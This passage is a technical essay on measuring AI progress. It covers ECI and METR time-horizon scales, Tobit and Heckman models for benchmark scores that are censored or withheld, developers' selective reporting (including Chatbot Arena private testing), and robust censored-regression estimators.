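Lewis first objects to the ECI's S-curve. On a benchmark with α = 1, scores of 27%, 50% and 88% lie at about −1, 0 and 2, so the second step counts as twice the first. That ratio comes from the choice of curve. The clipped line would make the second step 1.65 times the first and fit the scores about as well. The method also assumes that all benchmarks follow the same curve apart from difficulty and slope, which Lewis finds doubtful for tests as different as chess puzzles and coding. Without that assumption, the data can be used to infer only which models are more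 capable, not by how much. Choi states the more general result that any order-preserving transformation of the capabilities leaves the data equally probable, provided the analyst adjusts the tests' curves to match.

Lewis denies that each additional hour of time horizon represents the same gain in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes between these two consecutive versions was larger than the entire increase from zero to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same step is 5 points, compared with 24 points from the original GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

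Taking logarithms removes most of this conflict. According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as the estimate from METR's tasks. Lewis suggests, however, that both measures could share a distortion. Benchmarks released since 2024 focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite switches from very short tasks to longer ones at about the same capability level. Steady progress could therefore have looked like an acceleration on both scales. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the index may have adjusted correctly for the sharper tests.

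People who use the indices concede part of Lewis's argument. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in the sense that equal gains should in theory be equally impressive, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in it. One commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Ho and colleagues defend the scale on practical grounds, arguing that many of its uses do not require its numbers to have an intuitive meaning. The scale's forecasts can be tested because it predicts benchmark scores it was not fitted to and time horizons measured by someone else. Lewis expects the broad picture to hold under a different choice of curve. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank changes little, since the two correlate at about 0.97.

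This defence works better for predicting hidden scores than for measuring acceleration. Tobit requires a scale on which the trend is linear and the errors have the same normal distribution at every date, but the units need not be equal in any deeper sense. If such a scale exists, the analyst can estimate a hidden result on it and convert the estimate back into a benchmark score or a time horizon, whose meaning does not depend on the scale. A claim that progress has doubled in speed cannot be converted this way, because it can be true on one scale and false on another that ranks the models identically.

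An analyst may not be able to tell from the exact scores which scale is right, as the invented test of one-hour tasks shows. The analyst can still fit the trend on each plausible scale, convert every estimate into the same observable quantity, and report the spread. For the hidden model of year 5, the estimated time horizon would range from 16 to 34 hours, before allowing for other sources of error.

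## Whether withholding follows a known cut-off

Even on the right scale, Tobit fills in hidden results correctly only if the analyst knows why they are hidden. The analyst has to know the cut-off, the number of hidden results and their dates, and whether a result is withheld has to depend only on whether it crosses the cut-off. Results capped by a test's maximum score roughly meet these conditions, but results that a developer chose not to publish may meet none of them.

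### Two worlds with the same published scores

Suppose developers finish four models at each of three dates, and outsiders know that all twelve models exist. The developers publish every score at date 0 but withhold one at date 1 and two at date 2. The table fills these gaps in two ways.

| Date | Published scores | Hidden, if developers hide strong results | Average of all four | Hidden, if developers hide weak results | Average of all four |
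|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 45, 50, 55 | none | 47.5 | none | 47.5 |
| 1 | 50, 55, 60 | 75 | 60 | 35 | 50 |
| 2 | 60, 65 | 80, 85 | 72.5 | 40, 45 | 52.5 |

Average progress is 12.5 points per period in the first scenario and 2.5 in the second, although the published scores are identical. Even with a thousand models at each date, the published scores would still be consistent with both rates if the pattern of gaps were the same.

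A Tobit model with a cut-off of 70 treats every hidden score as above 70 and estimates about 10.8 points a period. That estimate is reasonably close to the true rate in the first world but more than four times the true rate in the second. The analyst can't rule out this cut-off from the published scores, because none is above 65. Both the figure of 70 and the assumption that the hidden scores lie above it have to come from outside the record.

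The two worlds also have different frontier trends. The best scores at the three dates are 55, 75 and 85 in the first world, an average rise of 15 points a period, and 55, 60 and 65 in the second, a rise of 5. In the second world, the published scores alone give the right frontier trend because the hidden models never had the best score. Hiding weak results therefore distorts a frontier trend much less than hiding strong ones.

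### Why a developer might hold a result back

In the second world, the developers published a score of 40 at date 0 but withheld scores of 40 and 45 at date 2. No fixed limit explains this, but a limit that rises with the competition does, since 40 was respectable at date 0 and embarrassing at date 2.

Other motives would hide other results. The table sets out how the limit might behave under each.

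| Motive | Results at risk | Behaviour of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals score higher | Low | Rises whenever a rival publishes a better score |
| The result shows a dangerous ability | High, on tests of that ability | Follows the company's view of the risk, which can change as defences improve |
| The result would help competitors | Probably high | Depends on how far ahead the company thinks it is |
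| A law or government order applies | Whatever the rule covers | Changes on the day the rule takes effect, perhaps in one country only |
| The result does not suit the marketing | Mostly low | Differs between tests, depending on what the company wants to advertise |

A general rule that covers all of these is that company j publishes a score y at date t if

L(j, t) ≤ y ≤ U(j, t),

where L is a lower limit and U an upper one. Tobit in its usual form for benchmark scores has no lower limit and an upper limit that the analyst knows. If both limits operate, a missing score could lie on either side. With hidden scores of 35 at date 1, and 40 and 85 at date 2, average progress in the example would be 7.5 points a period.

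Companies can use versions of the same test that have different measuring ranges. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three companies included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version that asks for one correct answer, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. When the test's maker, SecureBio, ran its recommended version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its saturation point. If so, 59% was close to the ceiling, and an analyst who set the cut-off at 100% would have mistaken the tie for a lack of progress.

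### When an analyst can ignore the reason for a gap

Statisticians still use a classification of missing data from Rubin's 1976 paper. It groups cases by what the chance of a value being missing is related to.

Scores are missing completely at random if the gaps are pure chance, and missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on things the analyst can see, such as the release date. They are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the hidden score itself, even among models that are alike in everything the analyst can see.

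In the example, the share of scores that developers publish falls from all of them to three quarters and then to half. If a record like this covered many models, it would rule out the first class but not the second. In the second class, chance alone determines which scores are missing at each date, so the published averages of 47.5, 55 and 62.5 would be right and progress would be 7.5 points a period. That rate is exactly midway between the other two answers from the same record. Both of the original worlds belong to the third class.

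Scores censored in an ordinary Tobit model are also missing not at random, since a score above the cut-off is hidden because of its value. Tobit can still recover the trend because the analyst knows the rule exactly and can write it into the likelihood. When a developer decides which scores to withhold, the analyst doesn't know the rule, and classifying the scores as missing not at random establishes only that the rule matters.

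### Modelling the decision to publish

Heckman's selection model, which he set out in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979), estimates the rule along with the trend. It has two equations:

score: y = a + bt + e

publication: d = g + ht + kw + u, and the developer publishes if d > 0.

Here d is the developer's net benefit from publishing, which outsiders never see, and w is something besides the date that affects the decision to publish. The errors e and u follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the standard deviation of u is set to 1. A negative ρ means that models that are strong for their date are less likely to have published scores, while a positive ρ means this is true of weak ones. Unlike Tobit, this regression does not require specifying in advance whether high or low scores are hidden.

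The average published score at a given date is then

a + bt + ρσλ, where λ = φ(x)/Φ(x).

The symbols σ, φ and Φ have the same meanings as in the Tobit formulas, and x is the value at which Φ(x) equals the share of scores that developers publish. λ is larger when developers withhold more scores. To calculate the share and use the method, the analyst must know how many models had their scores withheld, and when.

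Suppose first that there is no w, so only the date affects publication. The table applies the formula to the shares in the example, with ρσ set to −12.5 for the world where strong results are hidden and +12.5 for the other.

| Date | Share published | λ | Predicted average if b = 12.5 | Predicted average if b = 2.5 | Actual published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
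| 1 | 75% | 0.42 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.80 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The two opposite accounts fit the published averages equally well because λ rises almost linearly over time and so looks like part of the trend. The spread of the published scores doesn't reveal the sign of ρ either, because it depends on ρ². The exact shape of their distribution could reveal the sign, but only if the errors are normally distributed.

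The variable w can help show whether developers are hiding strong results or weak ones. Suppose two groups of models from the same date are equally capable on average, but developers publish 90% of the scores in the first group and 50% in the second for some unrelated reason. λ is then 0.20 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. The second group's published average will be about 7.5 points lower than the first's if developers are hiding strong results (ρσ = −12.5), and about 7.5 points higher if they are hiding weak ones (ρσ = 12.5).

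This works only if w affects whether a result is published and is related to capability only through the date. Variables that meet both conditions are hard to find in AI.

| Candidate for w | Why it affects publication | Why it may be tied to capability |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator's free staff time | A busy evaluator skips models | Evaluators may test the strongest or riskiest models first |
| A new disclosure law or secrecy order | It changes what developers can or must publish | It starts on a particular date, so its effect blends into the trend unless some developers are exempt |
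| A company's publishing habits | Some companies report more than others | Companies also differ in how good their models are |
| A rival's release in the same week | It changes how a score will look | Companies can choose their release dates, and rivals often improve together |
| Public model weights | Anyone can run the tests | A company may keep its strongest model closed |

Staff time is the most promising of these. METR attributed several gaps in its record to limited capacity, and a shortage of evaluators in a given month should not affect a model's capability. But METR also prioritizes evaluations that inform risk assessments, so an analyst would need to know the order of its queue and the reasons for that order. Staff time would also explain only the gaps in an evaluator's record, not a company's decision to keep its own scores private. And with 13 models in Epoch AI's recent frontier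 trend, the estimate would be very imprecise even with a perfect w.

### A limit that may depend on the score

When a developer does publish a bound, an analyst cannot tell from the record alone whether the developer chose it with the hidden score in mind. Anastasios Tsiatis proved this in 1975 in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, which concerns survival data. A patient who dies of one disease cannot later die of another, so researchers observe only the first event and its type.

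A bounded benchmark score has the same structure. Each model has a true score and a limit above which its developer gives only a bound. The public learns the lower of these two numbers and which one it is. Tsiatis showed that however the two numbers are related, some pair of independent numbers would produce exactly the same observations.

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 40 have a published score of 60, 15 have a published score of 70 and 15 have a published score of 90. The developers describe the other 30 only as "above 65". One explanation is that half the developers, whatever their models' scores, never give exact figures above 65. The hidden scores would then resemble the published scores above 65, with 15 at 70 and 15 at 90, and the average of all 100 would be 72. But the average would be 75 if developers gave bounds only for models that scored 90, and 69 if they did so only for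 models that scored 70.

This is enough to hide a trend. If developers concealed scores of 70 one year and 90 the next, the true average would rise by six points while the published scores stayed the same.

A fixed cut-off avoids the problem of a limit that depends on the score. A test's ceiling is therefore safer to use as a limit than a company's announcement, even when both are recorded as "above 95%". Analysts have to establish that the limit is fixed from the test's design or a stated policy, because they can't tell from the scores.

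### What silence implies

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where a seller knows a product's quality and can choose whether to reveal it. Their theories give reasons to expect the hidden quality to be low or high, but do not identify its value.

An argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981 implies that outsiders will take a withheld benchmark score as a sign of a low one. In a simple example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer wants outsiders to think its model is as good as possible. If no one published, outsiders would assume that each model scored the average, 50. Every developer with a better score would then publish it. Outsiders would know that the remaining scores were below 50 and would assume 25, so developers with scores above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible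 score has nothing to gain from publishing.

The argument requires that publishing does the developer no harm, that outsiders can verify the score and that they know the developer has one. Robert Verrecchia dropped the first condition in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Disclosure may harm a firm, for instance by informing its competitors. If publishing harms a developer as much as losing 10 points of reputation would, developers with scores below 20 stay silent. Outsiders then assume a score of 10 for a silent developer, which equals a score of 20 minus the 10-point loss from publishing.

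*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the condition that outsiders know whether a firm has the information. A firm with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for a firm that has no news. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test. Developers with scores below about 41 then benefit from staying silent, because outsiders assume a score of about 41 for any developer that reports nothing. This model fits AI results well, since outsiders often don't know whether a company has run a particular benchmark.

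Both theories have a cut-off, but the hidden scores lie below it, so a Tobit model with an upper limit would have the direction wrong. A lower limit would not be enough in Dye's case, because many of the missing scores would not exist.

The theories assume that a higher score is always better for the company. But a high score on a test of dangerous abilities can hurt the company, because it may alarm regulators or help attackers choose which model to steal. Suppose that publishing a score above 80 lowers a developer's payoff by 60 points, while publishing a lower score carries no penalty. Developers then publish scores between about 43 and 80 and withhold the rest. Outsiders assume that a silent developer scored about 43, the average of the withheld scores. But about a third of the withheld scores are above 80 and the rest are below 43, so few are close to that average.

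Which scores a company withholds also depends on its audience. If it mainly wants to reassure a regulator about a test of weapons knowledge, a low score is good news, so by Grossman and Milgrom's argument a withheld score suggests a high result rather than a low one. The same company may also want to impress investors with high coding scores. An analyst would therefore need a separate assumption about which scores are withheld for each kind of test, and perhaps for each company.

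### Evidence on selective reporting

Outsiders can study only what companies or testers have disclosed, so the research is mostly about exaggeration and the choice of tests. It gives little direct evidence on whether companies withhold high scores.

The number of withheld results is hard to establish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one model's. The most common benchmark, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements.

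A missing score is therefore normal and doesn't necessarily mean that a developer decided to hide something. Only one of the eleven developers used each of 146 benchmarks, which leaves 1,460 gaps. Many of those scores probably never existed. Some of the others may be public elsewhere, because Baack and colleagues covered announcements but not the longer technical reports. They consider the highlighted benchmarks a selection for an outside audience, and found that developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models.

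The scores that companies publish seem accurate on at least one test. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on the best available model from each of eight developers and compared its results with the reported scores. None of the differences was statistically significant. One of the eight reported scores, for Mistral's model, came from a third party. Of the seven that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would be higher about one time in 16, so this is weak evidence of a small exaggeration. The comparison needed a published score for each model, so it could not detect withholding.

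Ho and colleagues looked for selective reporting across many benchmarks. They divided the benchmarks into those on which at least one of eight leading labs had published a result and those on which none had. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the groups would be similarly difficult. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that labs had reported. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, that is two to three months of progress.

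Repeated random splits of the benchmarks produced gaps as large as the real one fairly often, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark fixed the scale. The real gap is therefore not statistically significant, but with only 19 benchmarks the test could easily miss a modest bias.

The method sorts benchmarks, not individual results, so it also doesn't test whether labs hide high scores. If a lab published one model's score on a benchmark and withheld a stronger model's, the benchmark would still count as reported, and the withheld score would be missing from the data. That missing score would not predictably lower the stronger model's estimate on one group of benchmarks relative to the other. A model with no public scores would not enter the comparison.

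The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site before release. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4. A company could then release the version with the highest rating and keep the other ratings private.

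Picking the highest of several versions' ratings exaggerates quality even if the versions are identical, because each rating includes some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the effect. It points out that the intervals around the two identical submissions overlap. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in after release. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their paper gives it as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. A technical note,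 *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation's result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to put in.

Different standard errors explain much of the disagreement over identical versions. The best of 27 independent ratings is on average 2 standard errors too high, and the best of 50 is 2.25 standard errors too high. The intervals in the experiment of Singh and colleagues imply a standard error of about 11 points, so 27 identical versions would gain about 22. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 versions implies a standard error of about 5, so 27 versions would gain about 10. LMArena is right that the gain from luck fades with more votes. But if the versions really differ, the company also gains by choosing the one that voters like best, and new votes do not remove that advantage.

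The programmer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first public replies did not address the incentive to test dozens of models and leave the worse scores unpublished. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in May 2025, still lets companies test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. If a company has tested more than ten models in parallel, the site now marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

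This kind of withholding hides low scores, so it resembles the second world of the example. It would distort a frontier trend only slightly if all the hidden models were weaker versions of public ones. Luck in the winning score would still cause some bias, but that bias would steepen the trend only if companies tested more versions, or gained more from each, over time. Arena ratings also do not enter the ECI directly, because Epoch AI uses only benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

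Chance can inflate the top scores on a benchmark even when no results are withheld. The record on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose 13 times during 2025. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much chance inflates the current leaders' scores, and seven of those rises were smaller than that estimate. Any frontier trend built from record scores has the same bias.

Correcting for hidden versions would require knowing how many there were, which outsiders don't. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its lead over a rival stopped being statistically convincing. That number depends on how similar the versions are. Closely related versions tend to get the same questions right on a fixed benchmark, so testing another one adds little chance of a lucky high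 score. In their scenarios, 27 related versions call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Of 394 claims that one company's model beat the model ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even if nobody had hidden anything. The claim for first place was supported under that assumption. It would still be supported with up to 17 hidden versions if the scores of every pair of versions had a correlation of at least 0.56, but with only up to eight once they allowed for uncertainty in their other inputs.

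Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask companies how many candidates they tested and request a record showing that they fixed the list of candidates before seeing any results. They warn that a declared number alone would not prove that a company had followed this procedure. Analysts of AI trends need similar information about models whose scores are missing, including the models' dates and the rule for withholding the scores.

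## Whether the errors are normal and enough exact scores remain

Even with a fixed, public cut-off, Tobit can give the wrong rate of progress. It assumes that the errors around the trend are normal and have the same spread at every date, and it needs exact scores from the period being studied. Frontier AI results often meet neither requirement.

### Unequal and non-normal errors

With complete data, unequal or non-normal errors can make the least-squares slope less precise but don't bias it, provided they average zero at every date. Such errors can bias Tobit, because it uses the spread of the visible scores to estimate how far the hidden ones lie beyond the cut-off. In the earlier example, the cut-off is 2 and the true average in year 4 is 4. If the standard deviation is 1 in the early years but 2 in year 4, 84% of that year's scores exceed the cut-off. An analyst who assumes a standard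 deviation of 1 throughout would conclude from that share that the average is one unit above the cut-off, at 3.

Hurd (1979), in *Estimation in truncated samples when there is heteroscedasticity* (errors with unequal spread), calculated how large such biases can be when half the cases have one standard deviation and half have another. Amemiya, in *Advanced Econometrics*, describes some of these biases as "extremely large". Arabmazar and Schmidt (1981) found smaller biases for censored samples, in which, unlike in truncated samples, the number of hidden cases is known. The table applies Arabmazar and Schmidt's design to an upper cut-off, with standard deviations of 1 and 2.

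| True average | Share hidden | Tobit estimate of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 below the cut-off | 23% | 1.03 below |
| At the cut-off | 50% | 0.05 above |
| 1 above | 77% | 1.34 above |
| 2 above | 91% | 2.81 above |

The estimates approach these values as the sample grows, so more data would not remove the bias. In the last row, about seven in eight visible scores come from the more erratic half, because the other half rarely falls below the cut-off. So Tobit overestimates the typical spread, and therefore the distance to the hidden scores.

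If the four rows were successive years, each estimated separately, true progress would be 1 unit a year, but the estimates would rise by 1.1, 1.3 and then 1.5 units, so progress would falsely appear to accelerate. The truncated model does far worse. When the true average is 1 unit above the cut-off, it estimates an average nearly 13 units above the cut-off.

A model can be wrong about the hidden scores and still fit the recorded scores well. Nelson (1981), in *A Test for Misspecification in the Censored Normal Model*, examined a similar mixture in which the true average lay half a unit beyond the limit. The model's estimate of that average was off by 0.164, but its prediction of the average recorded value, with censored cases entered at the limit, was off by only 0.005.

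In *An Investigation of the Robustness of the Tobit Estimator to Non-Normality*, Arabmazar and Schmidt (1982) examined how Tobit performs when the errors are not normally distributed. One distribution they used was Student's t with five degrees of freedom, which is symmetrical like the normal curve but produces more extreme values. The table compares two groups whose true averages differ by 1 unit, such as models released a year apart. The errors have a standard deviation of 1, which Tobit has to estimate.

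| Lower group's true average | Higher group's true average | Estimated difference | Estimate for the higher group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below the cut-off | 1 below | 0.99 | 1.02 below |
| 1 below | At the cut-off | 1.04 | 0.02 above |
| At the cut-off | 1 above | 1.14 | 1.22 above |
| 1 above | 2 above | 1.17 | 2.93 above |
| 2 above | 3 above | 1.22 | 5.73 above |

Tobit estimates the slope much more accurately than the level. In the last row, it nearly doubles the higher group's distance from the cut-off but exaggerates the difference between the groups by only 22%, because most of the error is common to both. Chay's estimates of changes in relative earnings were robust to non-normal errors for a similar reason. With the same kind of AI data, the estimated yearly rate is more reliable than the estimated capability of any hidden model.

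### Errors in AI scores

AI measurement errors seem to grow as models approach the limit of a test. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its time horizons gives the usual margin of error as about a factor of 2 in each direction, or two doublings from bottom to top. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans 3.5 doublings, and its upper side is wider than its lower side even on a logarithmic scale. These intervals cover only measurement error. The total error also includes real differences between models released at the same time, and the spread of those differences could follow another pattern.

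Different test set-ups also create unequal errors. A record may combine scores from a developer's own tuned software with scores from an outside evaluator's standard tools, much like the mixtures that Hurd studied. If developers moved to better set-ups over time, the errors would no longer average zero at each date, and the estimated slope would be wrong even with complete data.

Noise that affects only the exact scores makes Tobit inconsistent, even if the noise averages zero, as Stapleton and Young (1984) show in *Censored Normal Regression with Measurement Error on the Dependent Variable*. Such noise could arise if an analyst converted exact scores from several set-ups to a common scale with a rough formula, but left every "above 95%" unchanged. The conversion would make the exact scores look more spread out than the hidden ones. Stapleton and Young found that some estimators based on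 the average recorded score remain consistent, so the analyst would not have to discard the data.

Models from one family are likely to have similar errors, because they share training data and methods. This makes the sample less informative than it looks, though it does not in itself bias Tobit. Suppose twelve models come from four families of three, and errors within a family have correlation 0.5. Their average is then only as precise as the average of six unrelated models, and the usual formula understates the margin of error by about 30%.

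Shared errors can also help when comparing models. METR tests models on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of tasks raises all their horizons together. METR therefore considers comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, though it still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### The best of several noisy scores

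A frontier trend uses only the highest scores, and luck inflates these as it inflates the best of several Chatbot Arena ratings. Suppose several equally capable models come out at about the same time, and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have normally distributed measurement errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies.

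| Models competing for the record | Average error of the best score | Standard deviation of that error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | +1.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | +1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | +2.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | +3.1 | 1.2 |

A constant excess would raise the whole line without changing its slope. But if the number of close competitors grew from two to ten over two years, luck alone would add about 1 point a year to the measured trend. This is small compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, though it would matter more when comparing two short periods. The errors of the best scores are also skewed upwards, and their spread shrinks as the number of competitors grows, so they violate both of Tobit's assumptions about errors, that they are normal and that their spread is constant.

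Epoch AI's rule adds another kind of selection, because a model counts only if it beats every earlier score. Suppose the record is 150 and a new model's true level is 151. With a standard error of 2 points, the model has a 69% chance of beating the record, and its average score when it does is 152. A model with a true level of 149 has a 31% chance, and its average score when it beats the record is 151.3. A model far above the record would beat it with almost any error, so the bias is largest when progress comes in small steps.

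An analyst could correct for this by dividing each model's factor in the likelihood by its probability of beating the previous record, as in the truncated version of Tobit. This works only if the previous record is known exactly. If the current record is "at least 16 hours" and the next model also gets "at least 16 hours", the analyst can't tell whether the second model set a new record and so belongs in the frontier series.

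### Tests of the Tobit assumptions

The simplest tests compare an observed quantity with the fitted model's prediction of it. Nelson's test compares the share of exact scores in the data with the share the model predicts. If the model is misspecified, the two shares tend to differ by more than chance would explain.

Nelson tried the test on simulated data in which half the cases had twice the standard deviation of the rest. The test was set to reject a correct model 5% of the time.

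| Cases | True average, relative to the limit | Wrong model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Half a unit on the hidden side | 12% |
| 100 | Half a unit on the visible side | 6% |
| 250 | Half a unit on the hidden side | 24% |
| 500 | Half a unit on the hidden side | 46% |
| 1,000 | Half a unit on the visible side | 96% |

With a correct statistical model and 100 cases, the test rejected the model 7% of the time, so at that size it could barely distinguish a correct model from a wrong one. Epoch AI's recent frontier trend has 13 AI models. Scaling down the results for 500 and 1,000 cases gives a rejection rate of about 6% to 8% for a sample of 13, hardly more than the false alarm rate.

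Later tests check for more kinds of error. Acerenza and colleagues describe one by Drukker that checks whether the errors have the skewness and frequency of extreme values of a normal distribution. Their own test divides the outcomes and the explanatory variable into ranges and compares the observed share of cases in each combination of ranges with the share Tobit predicts. In their simulations, its false alarm rate was adequate in large samples. The test needs enough cases to fill these combinations, and thirteen models would leave most of them empty.

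*A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification* (Li, Song and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that does not need such ranges. In this test, an exact score's residual is its difference from the fitted line, and a hidden score's residual is the average error that the model implies for a case beyond the cut-off. If the model is right, the residuals should average zero at every level of the fitted line. The test therefore sorts the cases by that level, keeps a running total of the residuals, and records the total's largest distance from zero. It then uses simulated random weights to find how large that distance would typically be if the model were right, allowing for uncertainty in the fitted line.

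The test cannot detect errors that cancel out among cases at the same point on the trend line. For example, if one developer's models were always above the trend and another's were equally far below it, a trend based only on dates could still pass. Li and colleagues therefore warn that passing the test does not prove the Tobit model correct.

The newest AI models present a more basic obstacle to the test. Suppose all recent scores are hidden and the fitted line is four standard deviations above the cut-off. The residual for each hidden score is then almost zero, because the regression already puts the probability that the score is beyond the cut-off at nearly one. The residual would be almost zero whether the true scores were just above the cut-off or far above the line, so more such cases would not make the test more informative.

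### Two methods that do not need normal errors

If a test rejects Tobit, or the sample is too small for the test to be informative, the analyst can use a method with weaker assumptions. James Powell developed two in the 1980s, though both still require a known cut-off.

Powell (1984), in *Least Absolute Deviations Estimation for the Censored Regression Model*, relies on the median, the middle value. A cut-off does not change the median as long as more than half of the cases lie below it. If the scores are 1, 3 and 9, recording the last as "above 5" leaves the median at 3. For an upper cut-off c, the method works as follows:

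1. Choose a candidate line, a + bt.
2. Wherever the line is above c, replace it with c.
3. Enter each hidden score as c, and measure the distance between every recorded score and the capped line.
4. Choose the line for which these distances have the smallest sum.

The method minimizes ∑ |y − min(a + bt, c)|. The errors must have a median of zero at every date, but they may be skewed and their spread may change. Khan and Powell (2001) caution that a computer search can stop at a line that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The analyst should therefore start the search from several places.

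The second method needs symmetrical errors and uses averages. Hiding high scores makes the recorded scores lopsided, and Powell (1983), in *Symmetrically Trimmed Least Squares Estimation for Tobit Models*, restores the balance by trimming the low scores to match:

1. Start with any line that is below the cut-off at some dates.
2. Drop every date at which the line is at or above the cut-off.
3. At each remaining date, measure the distance from the line up to the cut-off.
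4. Raise any score that is further than this below the line until it is exactly that far below. Enter the hidden scores at the cut-off.
5. Fit a new line by least squares, and repeat until it stops moving.

For example, if the line is at 60 and the cut-off at 70, a score of 45 becomes 50. The balance can also hold for a wrong line that leaves no usable dates, so Powell defines the estimate as the line that minimizes a separate measure of fit.

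The next table applies both methods to the running example, where progress is 1 unit a year, the cut-off is 2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Year | True average | Median recorded score | Range of scores after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | No usable scores |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | No usable scores |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | No usable scores |

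The slope comes from years 0 and 1, because from year 2 on the median recorded score would be the same even if the true averages were 2, 30 and 400. Powell states that cases where the true line is beyond the limit give "no information" about the slope. If every case is hidden, many different lines fit equally well.

*Estimating censored regression models in the presence of nonparametric multiplicative heteroskedasticity* (Chen and Khan, 2000) cites two studies in which the median-based approach could not produce an estimate because too few cases had a median on the visible side of the cut-off. It proposes using two visible percentiles instead. Suppose the cut-off is 2, and at some date the 10th percentile is 1.0 and the 25th is 1.6. On a normal curve, these percentiles lie 1.28 and 0.67 standard deviations below the average, so the standard deviation must be about 1 and the average about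 2.3, which is beyond the cut-off. The method allows the spread to differ between dates but assumes that the shape of the curve stays the same, and it requires enough models at each date to estimate two percentiles. A second version estimates the shape from the data and needs more models.

The weaker assumptions also make estimates less precise. In Powell's simulations with 200 cases, half of them hidden on average, Tobit was about three times as efficient as symmetric trimming when the errors were normal. Trimming also tended to overestimate the slope slightly, because steep lines leave fewer usable cases and produce more extreme estimates. But it did much better than Tobit when extreme errors were very frequent. Powell concluded from these simulations that unequal spread may harm Tobit estimates more than non-normal errors do, which makes METR's widening intervals a greater concern than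 the exact shape of the error distribution.

### When the newest models are all beyond the limit

Income surveys usually meet the condition for Powell's methods, because most people earn less than the cut-off in every year. The capped Social Security earnings were a harder case, but enough workers in the relevant groups earned less than the ceiling for Chay and Powell to estimate changes in the earnings gap with such methods.

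A frontier trend does not have a majority of exact scores, because it follows only the strongest models. Once these pass a test's limit, every new frontier score may be hidden. Weaker models still get exact scores, but including them would shift the estimate from the frontier trend to the trend for the average model.

Hiding even a few recent scores makes the current rate very uncertain. Suppose four frontier models come out at equal intervals over one year, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 ECI points. With all four exact scores, the standard error of that year's slope is 2.7 points a year. With only the first two, it is 8.5 points a year, more than half of the estimated trend of 14. A Tobit fit would reduce the standard error by using the bounds and the assumption that earlier years had the same slope, but an analyst looking for acceleration wants to test that assumption.

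METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. If the error is normal on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling, this bound contributes a factor of Φ(log₂(h/16)) to the Tobit likelihood, where h is the horizon that the trend predicts for the model's date.

| Horizon predicted by the trend | Probability of a result of at least 16 hours |
|---|---|
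| 4 hours | 0.02 |
| 8 hours | 0.16 |
| 16 hours | 0.50 |
| 32 hours | 0.84 |
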